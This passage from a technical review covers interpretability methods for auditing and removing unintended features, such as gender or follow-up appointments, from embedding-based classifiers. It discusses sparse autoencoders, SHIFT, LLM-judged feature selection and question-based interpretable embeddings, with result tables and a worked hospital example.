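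An auditor can train several autoencoders and trust the stable entries, meaning those that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues built a combined autoencoder this way, and it copied its inputs with almost no loss of accuracy. Checking for recurrence also catches a failure that label tests miss. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a language model could still write labels that scored well, but hardly any entries were stable. However, keeping only stable entries tends to discard rare ones, since unstable entries are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. An unintended feature such as a clinic's name may well be rare, so the auditor could miss it.

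### Features without an entry

An autoencoder with too few entries leaves some features out. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with planted texts using autoencoders for a small Gemma model. The one with about 16,000 entries found none of the planted links and often had no entry for the features involved. None of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". The one with about 65,000 entries found some of the links, along with a lot of noise.

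People may also remove entries on purpose. Jiang and colleagues suggest that about 4,000 of the 65,536 entries in the Llama autoencoder lack a label because Goodfire removed many harmful features. That may be sensible for a tool that lets users change a model's behavior, but those are the entries an auditor of a toxicity classifier would most want to see.

A feature's entry can stay at zero even when the feature is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe this as absorption, in which a specialised entry takes over part of a broader one. Suppose a note mentions a hospital in Boston, and "hospital" and "Boston" are perpendicular directions, both at strength 1. Two separate entries would incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single entry for "Boston hospital", pointing halfway between the two directions, rebuilds the same embedding at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If such notes are common,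 training favours the specialised entry, and the entry for "mentions a hospital" is then active for every hospital except those in Boston. An expert who uses that entry to count hospital notes will undercount them and have no reason to suspect the error.

The list leaves out part of the embedding. The top-k autoencoder for GPT-2 with 64 active entries explains 89.2% of the variance, which leaves more than a tenth unexplained. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of active entries, the error falls slowly as entries are added, in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of entries and α lies between 0.12 and 0.18. If that trend continued, halving the error would take between 47 and about 320 times as many entries. A classifier that runs on the original embeddings can still use the unexplained part. The auditor can calculate this part as x − x̂, but can train a probe on it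 only for an attribute that already has labels.

A much shorter list avoids some of these problems but loses detail. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, compress each embedding into 16 entries, each 0 or 1. On a collection of news articles, each entry was active in 34% to 40% of the articles, too many for it to stand for anything as narrow as "mentions a hospital". Iacus and Qi use the entries, alone and in combination, to select groups of articles for a person to read and compare. They add that the complete pattern of 16 depends partly on the starting weights.

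### Sparse features compared with plain probes

Studies disagree on whether classifiers do better with sparse features than with the embeddings themselves, as one might expect if sparse features captured what embeddings encode. Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. One study found that sparse features outperformed probes on the last token's hidden state, but sparse features pooled over all tokens can draw on more of the text than such a probe can. When a second study added ordinary probes that learn how much weight to give each token, the apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies also differed in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

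In theory, the list could either help or hurt a probe. The encoder calculates the list from the embedding, so the list can't contain information about an attribute that the embedding lacks. It can make the information easier to use, because the ReLU removes some of the interference that limits a linear probe. But the list also omits the part of the embedding that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and a probe with enough labels can learn an attribute's direction without needing a matching entry. Labels have a similar effect outside classification. In a benchmark that measures how well changing a model's hidden states makes it answer in a chosen language, directions computed from labelled examples scored 84.5 when applied to the ordinary hidden states and 42.3 with sparse features, according to the survey. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the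 whole gap.

A fair test also has to show that the names matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes on 20 selected entries with probes on the full hidden state and on 20 randomly chosen active entries. If the random entries did nearly as well, a good score would be weak evidence that the selected entries stand for the right features.

The reported gains come mostly from tasks without labels. Jiang and colleagues searched collections for texts with an implicit property, such as "model stuck in repetitive loop". Ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while sparse features returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections, sparse features generally matched or beat ordinary embeddings. They did best on chatbot data similar to the autoencoder's training data, and combining the two methods did better still. When Jiang and colleagues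 grouped solutions to school math problems using only the sparse features related to reasoning, the groups reflected how the solutions were written, while ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject.

Sparse features can also show why a classifier does well. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier finding that a single feature predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. The feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, a pattern that might not hold in texts from another source. A probe for AI-written text could have matched its accuracy without giving anyone a reason to look at the punctuation.

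### Using the list as an inventory

If a word table has no column for "gay", the classifier can't use the word directly. But a classifier may still be able to use gender or appointment dates even if the list of sparse features includes neither. A hospital therefore can't use the list to certify that its embeddings don't encode an attribute, or to count exactly how many notes have a given feature. For an attribute that it already suspects and has labels for, a probe is the better test.

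The list is useful for forming suspicions, because a wrong label then wastes only the time it takes to check. At five seconds each, reading all 61,521 labels would take about 85 hours, but the hospital can sort the entries by how much they differ between diagnoses and read the top few hundred. Suppose one of them is labelled "dates and appointments". Someone reads notes in which the entry is active, and similar notes in which it isn't, and finds it responds to follow-up appointments. The hospital can then label notes by whether they mention follow-up appointments and train a probe on the embeddings its classifier receives. A few hours of reading would have found an attribute that no probe had tested for, because nobody had thought to collect the labels.

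## Removing unintended features chosen by their meaning

The hospital has learned from the list of sparse features that its embeddings encode follow-up appointments. It now wants to remove that feature, as an expert would delete a column from a word table. Labelling notes and erasing the attribute with LEACE may be practical for one feature, but the list probably contains hundreds of others unrelated to the diagnosis, and nobody will label notes for each of them. Choosing features by their meaning takes less work. Someone reads the texts that activate a feature, decides whether the classifier should use it, and removes it if not.

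### Voting on word clouds

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) applied an early version of this idea without an autoencoder. It used small convolutional networks, an older kind of text classifier. Each network turned a text into only 30 learned features, and a final layer weighted these to choose a category. A feature responded to phrases of two, three or four words and took its value from the phrase in the text that matched it best. A word cloud could therefore show the feature's meaning, with the phrases that raised its value most in the largest type. One cloud showed "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

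Ten online workers looked at each word cloud and chose the category it suggested, or answered that it could be either. If the majority's answer differed from the category that the final layer's weights favoured, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled the feature shown in that cloud by fixing its weights at zero, then retrained the rest of the final layer.

The workers' judgments were informative. In an earlier trial with classifiers trained on 500 restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the F1 score most. Disabling the middle ten lowered it less, and disabling the bottom ten raised it slightly.

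A harder test was reducing gender bias in a classifier that told surgeons from nurses in Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used to test LEACE. Both professions have a gender imbalance, so classifiers often misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Based on the workers' answers, an average of 11.3 of the 30 features were switched off over three networks. The gender gap in false positives, which is the sum of the absolute differences between each gender's rate and the overall rate, fell from 0.250 to 0.163. The gap in false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

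Some gender information remained in phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which workers reasonably took as a sign of nursing. One annotator therefore went through the clouds again and disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. Disabling these features, 12 on average, reduced the bias further, while F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

In abuse detection, the same procedure disabled 12 of 30 features based on the workers' answers, but gender bias rose, both on texts from the same collection and on comments from another. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women, such as "these girls are terrible", and retraining without the other 12 may well have put more weight on them. The annotator's stricter rule disabled 18 features and reduced three of the four gaps, but it lowered F1 by about 4% on the first collection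 and 1% on the second.

Disabling features also helped with texts from a new source. A classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling about 14 of its features based on the workers' answers lowered F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion.

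### Removing gender from a profession classifier

When a feature mixes gender with abuse, removing it also removes information the classifier needs to detect abuse, while keeping it leaves the gender information in. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that reading the 768 numbers of a BERT embedding would take far more work than reading 30 word clouds. Sparse features help with the mixing, since each tends to respond to one pattern. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a removal method called SHIFT, which also reduces the amount of reading.

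They tested it on a deliberately extreme case. The training set, taken from Bias in Bios, contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts the label perfectly in this set, so the labels give a classifier no basis for learning profession rather than gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a logistic regression on mean-pooled hidden states from Pythia-70M, a small language model.

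SHIFT first narrows hundreds of thousands of sparse features, from autoencoders throughout the model, down to those that matter to the classifier. For a text x and a feature with value a, the effect of removing the feature is

effect = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x) ≈ −a · (slope of m with respect to a)

where m is the classifier's loss. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in some biography, and the slope is −0.3, so that more of the feature means less loss. Setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. Testing every feature directly would take a separate run of the model for each, while one backward pass gives the slopes of many features at once. Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the actual value, which is slower but more accurate.

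This left 67 features from several layers of the model. Marks and colleagues read the passages that activate each feature most and the next tokens it makes more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including one that responds to words about women in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept the other 12, including one that responds to "nurse" and "RN". They then set the 55 to zero while the model ran and, in an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same one-sided biographies.

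| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
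| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An answer matches gender if it is "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so the answers of a classifier that ignores gender should match about 50% of the time. Since the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also show where the errors are. The original classifier correctly identified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. Removing the 55 features changed these figures to about 93% and 85%.

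Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for a single coordinate anywhere in the model, so their results on neurons are directly relevant to the coordinates of an embedding. They planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. Instead they used gender labels to find and remove the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and the classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time. In a separate survey, machine learning researchers rated how interpretable the most influential units in this task were, from 0 to 100. Sparse features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0. A hospital's doctors might find the features harder to read than these researchers did.

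Retraining helped here, but it undid about two thirds of the fairness improvement from LEACE. SHIFT removes gender features in early layers too, before later layers can spread the information, so retraining may have less of it to recover. The tests also differ in other ways, including the number of professions.

SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unintended feature in advance. But this experiment couldn't really test that advantage, because Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for. Pronouns and first names are also easy to recognise. A reader who saw a feature for follow-up appointments, with no hint that it mattered, might have failed to remove it.

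### Faster selection and automatic judges

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the search through the model with a lasso. They average the sparse features of one layer over a text's tokens, fit a lasso that predicts the profession from these averages, and read the features with the largest weights. A person can check what each of these features means, which is not possible with the arbitrary set of columns that a lasso keeps from an embedding. They also ran SHIFT on larger models. The table gives the share of professions predicted correctly, first overall and then in the worst group.

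| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 88.5%, 76.0% | 72.8%, 43.7% | 77.1%, 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1%, 89.0% | 94.2%, 92.4% | 96.0%, 90.3% |
| Lasso | 90.5%, 75.8% | 77.5%, 50.5% | 81.5%, 69.8% |
| Lasso, then retrained | 94.2%, 88.7% | 95.1%, 92.9% | 96.9%, 91.5% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3%, 67.7% | 90.1%, 86.8% | 94.7%, 91.5% |

Retraining after removal is optional for Pythia but close to essential for the larger Gemma models, where removal alone works much less well. The Gemma models' answers hardly depend on gender after removal (51.6% match it on Gemma-2-2B after SHIFT), so the remaining errors must have another cause. Setting dozens of features to zero may shift all the scores towards one profession, which retraining would correct by refitting the threshold.

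The lasso took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude the time an expert spends reading the selected features, which probably matters more. The methods selected 59 and 71 features, and at two minutes per feature, reading either list would take about two hours. A lasso also tends to keep only one of several features that carry the same information, so the expert may never see the others, and the retrained model could use them.

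The keyword method in the last row trains a classifier only on how similar a text is to 20 chosen words, such as "clinic" and "dissertation", so nobody has to find and remove the gender features. On Gemma-2-9B, its results are close to the best.

A language model can take over the reading. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. They rank each feature by

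I = (d · w)(ā₁ − ā₀)

where d is the feature's direction, w the classifier's weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ the feature's average values in the two categories. Suppose d·w is 0.5 and the averages are 0.8 and 0.2. The feature then adds 0.3 to the difference between the categories' average scores. Added up over all features, I gives the whole difference, apart from what the autoencoder fails to copy. An auditor who has found that women and men receive different average scores can use the same formula, with women and men as the two groups, to see which features are responsible.

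The judge receives five passages that activate a feature and five tokens it promotes, and rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the feature relates to gender and to profession. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If the judge and the researchers each labelled half of the features gender-related, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on 72% of them. The judge often missed real connections, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or more as related.

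The benchmark score is the share of the possible improvement that removal achieves:

S = (A_removed − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

Each A is the accuracy on balanced data, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the confound. Marks and colleagues' original result would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. Autoencoders with a top-k rule or a learned threshold per entry scored higher than those with an L1 penalty, and did best with 20 to 100 active entries. A single autoencoder was enough with these newer designs, whereas Marks and colleagues needed a separate one for each of many places in the model. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81 across autoencoders, so it is reasonable to skip the judge when choosing an autoencoder, but the correlation doesn't show that the judge's verdicts on single features are right.

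A second test by Karvonen and colleagues measures whether removing the features for one category also affects related categories. They train a probe for each category, then remove the features most important to one category. If the autoencoder separates the categories well, the probe for that category performs worse and the other probes perform as before.

### Judging features against written rules

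Wu and colleagues combine these pieces into a method for embedding-based classifiers, and add a penalty meant to deal with indirect influence. For their Mistral-7B embeddings they use an autoencoder with 65,536 entries, of which 20 may be active at a time. It uses one matrix W for both halves:

a = ReLU(xW), x̂ = aWᵀ

Each column of W is a feature's direction. Wu and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on 711,000 general requests to chatbots. Many of its entries were useless for a particular task. On the diagnosis data, for instance, 33,985 never became active.

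A second round of training, on the task's own texts, puts these dead entries to work. As in O'Neill and colleagues' method, they learn to rebuild what the active entries miss, r = x − x̂. If r̂ is the approximation that the 20 most responsive dead entries produce, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + 0.1 · ‖r − r̂‖

plus the usual pressure towards few active entries. The number of dead entries fell to 25,056 for diagnosis and from 29,498 to 12,185 for toxicity. The normalised copying error, where 0 is a perfect copy, fell from between 0.45 and 0.50 to between 0.23 and 0.34 on the three tasks. A good part of each embedding therefore still lies outside the list, so nobody judges it.

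GPT-4o-mini then reads the ten text fragments that activate a feature most strongly and summarises what they share. It can answer "Cannot Tell", and a separate request checks the summary against the fragments. GPT-4o-mini next rates the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", following written rules that Wu and colleagues adapted from earlier work. For toxicity, it rated a feature that responds to requests for somebody's home address as relevant, and rejected one that responds only to the word "According".

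Some of the model's other judgments are less convincing. In the task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, one feature's fragments mention a brand of Japanese mayonnaise, the video games Spyro and Diablo II, and Tina Turner's autobiography. The model described these as references to diverse cultures and rated the feature as relevant to helpfulness. A simpler reading is that the feature responds to names and titles, which are little evidence of whether an answer is helpful.

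The rule flags a feature as unintended only if the feature has a clear meaning and that meaning isn't relevant enough. Features that the judge can't interpret stay in by default. This protects accuracy, but the classifier may go on using those features.

### Subtracting features and penalising weights

Let W₋ contain only the directions of the flagged features. The first step subtracts these features from an embedding wherever they are active:

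x₊ = x − ReLU(xW₋)W₋ᵀ

The second step trains a logistic regression with weights θ on the result, and adds a penalty:

loss = CE(y, f(x₊)) + β · ‖θW₋‖₁

CE is the ordinary training loss of a classifier f with labels y. The penalty sums the absolute overlaps between θ and each flagged direction, and β sets the penalty's weight.

Subtracting an unintended feature in the first step can leave a trace of it in the embeddings, so the classifier is also penalised for using that feature. Suppose "follow-up appointment" lies along the first of two coordinates, with a note that has the feature at (1.5, 1) and a note without it at (−0.5, 1). Subtraction moves the first note to (0, 1) but leaves the second where it was, because the ReLU returns zero. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.5. A classifier with the weights (2, 1) still gives the notes different scores, 1 and 0, and its penalty is 2β.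 Reducing the first weight to zero removes the penalty, and both notes then score 1.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They trained the toxicity classifier on conversations written to train chatbots, then tested it on finding toxic requests among 2,853 from real users. The reward model's task was to pick the answer people preferred in each of 2,985 pairs. The diagnosis classifier's task was to distinguish pneumonia from infections of the upper airways, using a collection of 529 online conversations between patients and doctors. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation over six random seeds.

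| Method | Toxicity | Reward modelling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 41.0 ± 2.4 | 69.0 ± 1.0 | 63.2 ± 3.7 |
| Best baseline | 44.8 ± 1.8 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 65.2 ± 3.6 |
| Subtraction without the penalty | 40.8 ± 2.5 | 67.5 ± 1.3 | 64.1 ± 4.2 |
| Full method, without training on the task's texts | 49.5 ± 0.7 | 70.9 ± 0.2 | 63.3 ± 9.2 |
| Full method | 50.4 ± 0.6 | 72.4 ± 0.1 | 68.2 ± 6.1 |

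Early stopping ends training when the score on held-out texts no longer improves, and does not remove features. The best baselines are general methods for reducing overfitting that do not use the meanings of features. F1 suits the toxicity task better than accuracy because only 7.3% of the requests are toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 92.7% accurate.

### What the penalty adds

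Subtracting the flagged features without adding the penalty brought no measurable improvement. Scores were about level with early stopping on toxicity and diagnosis, and slightly lower on reward modelling. If the flagged features had influenced the classifier only directly, removing them from the input should have brought at least part of the improvement seen with the penalty. Wu and colleagues conclude that the influence continued through correlated features that remained in the input, much as the weight of the deleted word "gay" moved to "couple" when the toxicity classifier was retrained.

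The example with two notes suggests a second explanation. Subtraction may have left traces of the flagged features, and the penalty may have stopped the classifier from using them. The influence of those traces would still be direct. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

The penalty can also miss indirect influence, because it compares directions and doesn't account for how often features occur together. Suppose that notes with follow-up appointments also tend to mention a particular clinic. If the clinic's direction is (0.6, 0.8), weights along it overlap with the appointment's direction (1, 0) and incur a penalty of 0.6β. If the clinic's direction is (0, 1), the penalty is zero, and the classifier can freely use the clinic as a stand-in for the appointment. A first name such as "Alice" probably has a direction that overlaps with the one for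 gender, but the direction for a zip code that reveals race in a segregated city may not overlap with the one for race. The covariance that Zafar and colleagues limit would reflect both, as long as the score rises and falls with the attribute.

The comparisons also don't establish how much the judgments of meaning contribute. An autoencoder with 65,536 entries may yield thousands of flagged features, and their directions could cover much of the space. The penalty would then shrink nearly all of the classifier's weights to some degree, which can reduce overfitting whatever the features mean. Ordinary ridge regression reached only 42.7 on toxicity, so simple shrinkage is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen features would settle how much the meanings matter, but the comparisons don't include such a run.

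### How far the results reach

The toxicity result is the strongest, with a lead of 5.6 points over the best baseline, about seven times its standard error across seeds. The lead in reward modelling is also larger than the variation between seeds, but it is only one point, or about 29 of the 2,985 pairs. That lead also depends somewhat on β. The score peaked at 72.4 with β = 3 and stayed near that level from 0.75 to 6. Over the wider range they tried, Wu and colleagues report only that the score was at least 70.0, which beats early stopping but not the best baseline.

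The evidence is weak for diagnosis, which is unfortunately the task closest to the hospital's problem. The lead is 3.0 points with a standard error of about 2.9, so the description of the improvements as consistent and significant doesn't hold for this task.

Wu and colleagues cite fairness and privacy among the reasons for their work, but they didn't test a sensitive attribute. Their rules cover whether a feature is relevant to the task, not whether the classifier may use it. A patient's age is relevant to pneumonia, so a judge following such rules might keep it even if the hospital had decided against using it. In toxicity detection, a feature for "gay" might be kept because insults often contain the word. An organisation worried about gender or race would have to address these attributes in the rules, then measure the outcome separately for each group, as Marks and colleagues did.

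Anyone repeating the work will also have to choose between two versions of the rule. In the main text, a feature is kept only if it is rated "Yes", but in the appendix, "Probably" is enough. The choice could affect many features, since a cautious judge is likely to use the middle ratings often.

Wu and colleagues rejected covariance because estimating a rare feature's average strength would take tens of thousands of texts. A few thousand are enough if the margin of error is looser, and they need no labels because the autoencoder provides the feature's value and the classifier provides the score. A hospital could therefore use old notes that nobody has matched to a diagnosis.

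The average isn't even necessary. Covariance can be written as

Cov(z, s) ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ zᵢ · (sᵢ − s̄)

which subtracts the average score s̄ instead of the feature's average, and gives the same result. Scores exist for every text, so their average is easy to estimate. Rare features still make the result noisy. In 5,000 notes, a 1% feature occurs about 50 times, which fixes the average score of those notes to within 0.28 standard deviations at 95% confidence. That is enough to notice a strong dependence, though not a subtle one. A developer could therefore use Wu and colleagues' penalty in training and covariance afterwards, to look for proxies that the penalty missed.

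### Choosing what to remove and noticing failure

Anyone applying these methods first has to decide where to intervene. SHIFT changes the language model's internal computation, so it needs open weights and suitable autoencoders. A hospital that buys finished embeddings can change only the embeddings and the classifier. Wu and colleagues do this after training an autoencoder on the embeddings.

The rules for judging features need more thought than the mathematics. They should list forbidden features separately from irrelevant ones and specify how to handle a feature that mixes a forbidden property with a useful one. In *FIND*, the stricter annotator removed such features and accepted a small loss of accuracy, while the workers kept them and bias grew in abuse detection. The rules should also cover features without a clear meaning, which Wu and colleagues keep. If a language model does the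 judging, a person should independently rate a sample of perhaps a hundred features, including some that the model approved.

Retraining after removal is worth trying with every method, provided that the hospital compares the groups again afterwards. Several results point to a removal that has failed:

| Sign | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| The worst group still does much worse than the average on balanced data | The classifier still uses the feature, or removal has shifted its threshold |
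| The gap between groups returns after retraining | Other features carry the same information |
| The gap is larger than before removal | The remaining features mix the unintended property with a relevant one |
| Accuracy falls on texts from a new source as well as on familiar ones | The removed features were useful |
| Removing random features works equally well | The judgments of meaning added nothing |

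A small loss on texts like the training data is not a concern, because the classifier no longer uses a shortcut that worked on those texts. The newsgroup classifier lost 2.5 points on posts like those it was trained on and gained 6.8 points on web pages.

The first three signs require texts labelled for the attribute. These methods reduce the number of labels needed to choose what to remove, but checking the result still requires some. With 100 notes in each of four groups, the measured accuracy for each group has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. A sample that size would easily have revealed the original profession classifier's failure in its worst group, where it classified only a quarter of the biographies correctly. A hospital that removes 300 features can't collect 400 labelled notes for each, so it has to check only the few that would do the most harm if they remained.

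## Building inputs whose columns have stated meanings

The hospital could also replace the embeddings as the classifier's input instead of repairing them. Someone writes the column headings as questions about a note, and a language model fills in the answers. With embeddings, the classifier can still use a feature that is missing from the list of sparse features, because the embedding can encode it. If the input contains only answers to written questions, a feature without a question can reach the classifier only through answers to correlated questions or through errors in the answers.

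### A table of questions and answers

A question-based embedding has one column per yes/no question, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Building a classifier on it takes four steps.

1. Write the questions. An expert can do this, or a language model can, given a description of the task and some example texts.
2. Have a language model answer every question for every text.
3. Drop the questions that don't help the prediction, and strike out those that the classifier should not use.
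4. Train a linear classifier on the remaining columns.

Suppose the hospital wants to tell pneumonia (scores above 0) from upper airway infections (scores below 0), and a note reads "Fever of 39.5 and a runny nose since Monday. Follow-up booked for Friday."

| Question | Weight | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have a high fever? | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Does the patient have chest pain? | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
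| Does the patient have a runny nose? | −1.4 | 1 | −1.4 |
| Does the note mention a follow-up appointment? | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 |
| **Score** | | | **+0.7** |

The score corresponds to a 67% probability of pneumonia. If a doctor reads the table and removes the last question, the score drops to −0.2 and the probability to 45%. The doctor can also add a question about shortness of breath, which requires one more answer per note and retraining. Experts can therefore name, check, remove and add columns again.

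Retraining can still move weight from the deleted question to a correlated one, such as the question about fever if feverish patients get more follow-up appointments. But the hospital can now measure this without labeling notes by hand, because the answers to the deleted question supply the values zᵢ for the covariance check.

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used this method to predict brain activity. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and two smaller models answered them for every stretch of ten words. A linear model then predicted the activity from the answers. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.116. This was 26% higher than with an older readable representation with 985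 columns, 5% higher than with BERT embeddings, and 7% lower than with the best embeddings from Llama models.

They then pruned the questions with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. With 29 questions left, the model still slightly outperformed the 985-column model in one listener (0.122 against 0.118). Anyone can read these 29 questions in a minute or two and object to one, which they couldn't do with the partly arbitrary set of coordinates that a lasso keeps from an embedding.

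A language model can also prune questions by their meaning. For four classification datasets, including film reviews and financial news, Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 questions in total and then pick the ones relevant to each dataset, about 26 on average. They measured how much further apart texts from different categories were than texts from the same category. Pruning doubled this gap, from 0.095 to 0.191. Wu and colleagues had a model make similar judgments about sparse features, but it first had to guess each feature's meaning from ten text fragments, whereas GPT-4 could judge each question from its wording.

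### Choosing questions by contrast

A language model that sees only example texts tends to write questions that fit nearly all of them. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) also give the model texts that the questions should exclude. For example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles, but "Does it live in water?" is too broad because it also fits sharks.

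Sun and colleagues sorted 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters using ordinary embeddings. For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini was given 6 texts from it, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and wrote ten questions whose answer should be "yes" only for the 6 texts from the cluster. It then answered each question for ten new texts, half of them from the cluster. A question's quality is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside, so five out of five inside and one out of five outside gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After keeping at most four questions per cluster and removing near-duplicates, they had 9,614 questions.

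Few people would want to read 9,614 questions, so Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arrange questions in four levels. They split large clusters into smaller ones, write questions at each stage, and link each question to the one above it that it most strongly implies. For example, a question about a species of fly falls under one about insects. At five seconds per question, an expert could read the 213 questions at the top level in 18 minutes, while the 13,914 at the bottom would take more than 19 hours.

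An expert who removes a top question shouldn't automatically delete every question below it. For many pairs of levels, a language model judged that only a little over two thirds of the lower questions implied the upper question they were linked to. In one example, a question about whether the text relates to health or medical conditions falls under "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", although the two topics are different.

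The table compares these methods on three kinds of test, each scored out of 100. Similarity measures agreement with people's ratings of how alike two texts are. Clustering measures whether texts from the same category end up in the same group, and search measures whether relevant texts appear in the first ten results.

| Representation | Columns | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
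| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 10.6 | 24.0 |
| Questions written from examples, as in Benara and colleagues | 10,654 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Questions chosen by contrast, Sun and colleagues | 9,614 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Oda and colleagues, top level | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Oda and colleagues, third level | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Oda and colleagues, bottom level | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
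| AnglE, a dense embedding | 1,024 | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Contrast helps a great deal. When Oda and colleagues rebuilt the single-level method with 16,419 questions, it scored about the same as the bottom level of their hierarchy, so the hierarchy doesn't lower scores. The readable columns come fairly close to the dense embedding on similarity and clustering but fall far behind in search, where BM25, a refined form of word counting, scores 43.2.

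None of these tests involves training a classifier. The comparisons give every question equal weight, while a classifier can learn to ignore most of them. A few dozen questions written for one task may therefore do better than the top level's scores suggest, but this is a guess until someone tests it on that task.

### The price of an answer

According to Sun and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in a standard search collection would cost $244,551, or about 2.8 cents per passage, with 20 questions in each prompt. Instead, they collected the model's answers for about 1,000 texts per question and trained a small neural network for each question to predict the answer from a dense embedding. Answering the questions for the whole collection then costs $41.

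The cheaper answers come from non-linear probes, neural networks that guess each answer from an embedding nobody can read. Each column holds these guesses, which may be based on anything in the embedding that correlates with the answer. The networks agreed with GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time on the test texts, but only 12% of the correct answers were "yes", so always answering "no" would have achieved 88%. About a quarter of the networks' "yes" answers were wrong when judged against GPT-4o-mini's. If the error rates stayed the same for a question whose correct answer is "yes" for only 1% of texts, fewer than one in five "yes" answers would be right.

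A hospital doesn't need the shortcut. If its notes are about as long as those passages, answering 29 questions for each of 5,000 notes takes two prompts per note and costs less than a dollar at the same prices. Even 10,000 questions per note would cost about $140. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier system, CHiLL, that works this way on clinical notes, using questions written by experts.

In some methods, a 1 doesn't mean that the answer to the column's question is yes. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QIME*, generated 8,855 medical questions using a dictionary of medical concepts. In the version that needs no training, a column is 1 if its question is among the 256 whose embeddings are most similar to the text's embedding, whatever the answer. They list the top questions for a note about a patient with lung cancer and chest pain, whose scan showed no blocked heart artery but found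 that the cancer had spread. The third question is "Is there evidence of a bacterial infection affecting heart valves or cardiac tissue?" It resembles the note in subject, but nothing in the note suggests such an infection.

An expert who reads that column as an answer would misunderstand the classifier. Yet the similarity version scores higher than Tang and colleagues' version with predicted answers, 38.0 to 32.2 in medical search and 44.9 to 43.6 in clustering. A developer who chooses by these benchmark scores would therefore choose the version whose columns are easier to misread.

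### Similarity to chosen texts

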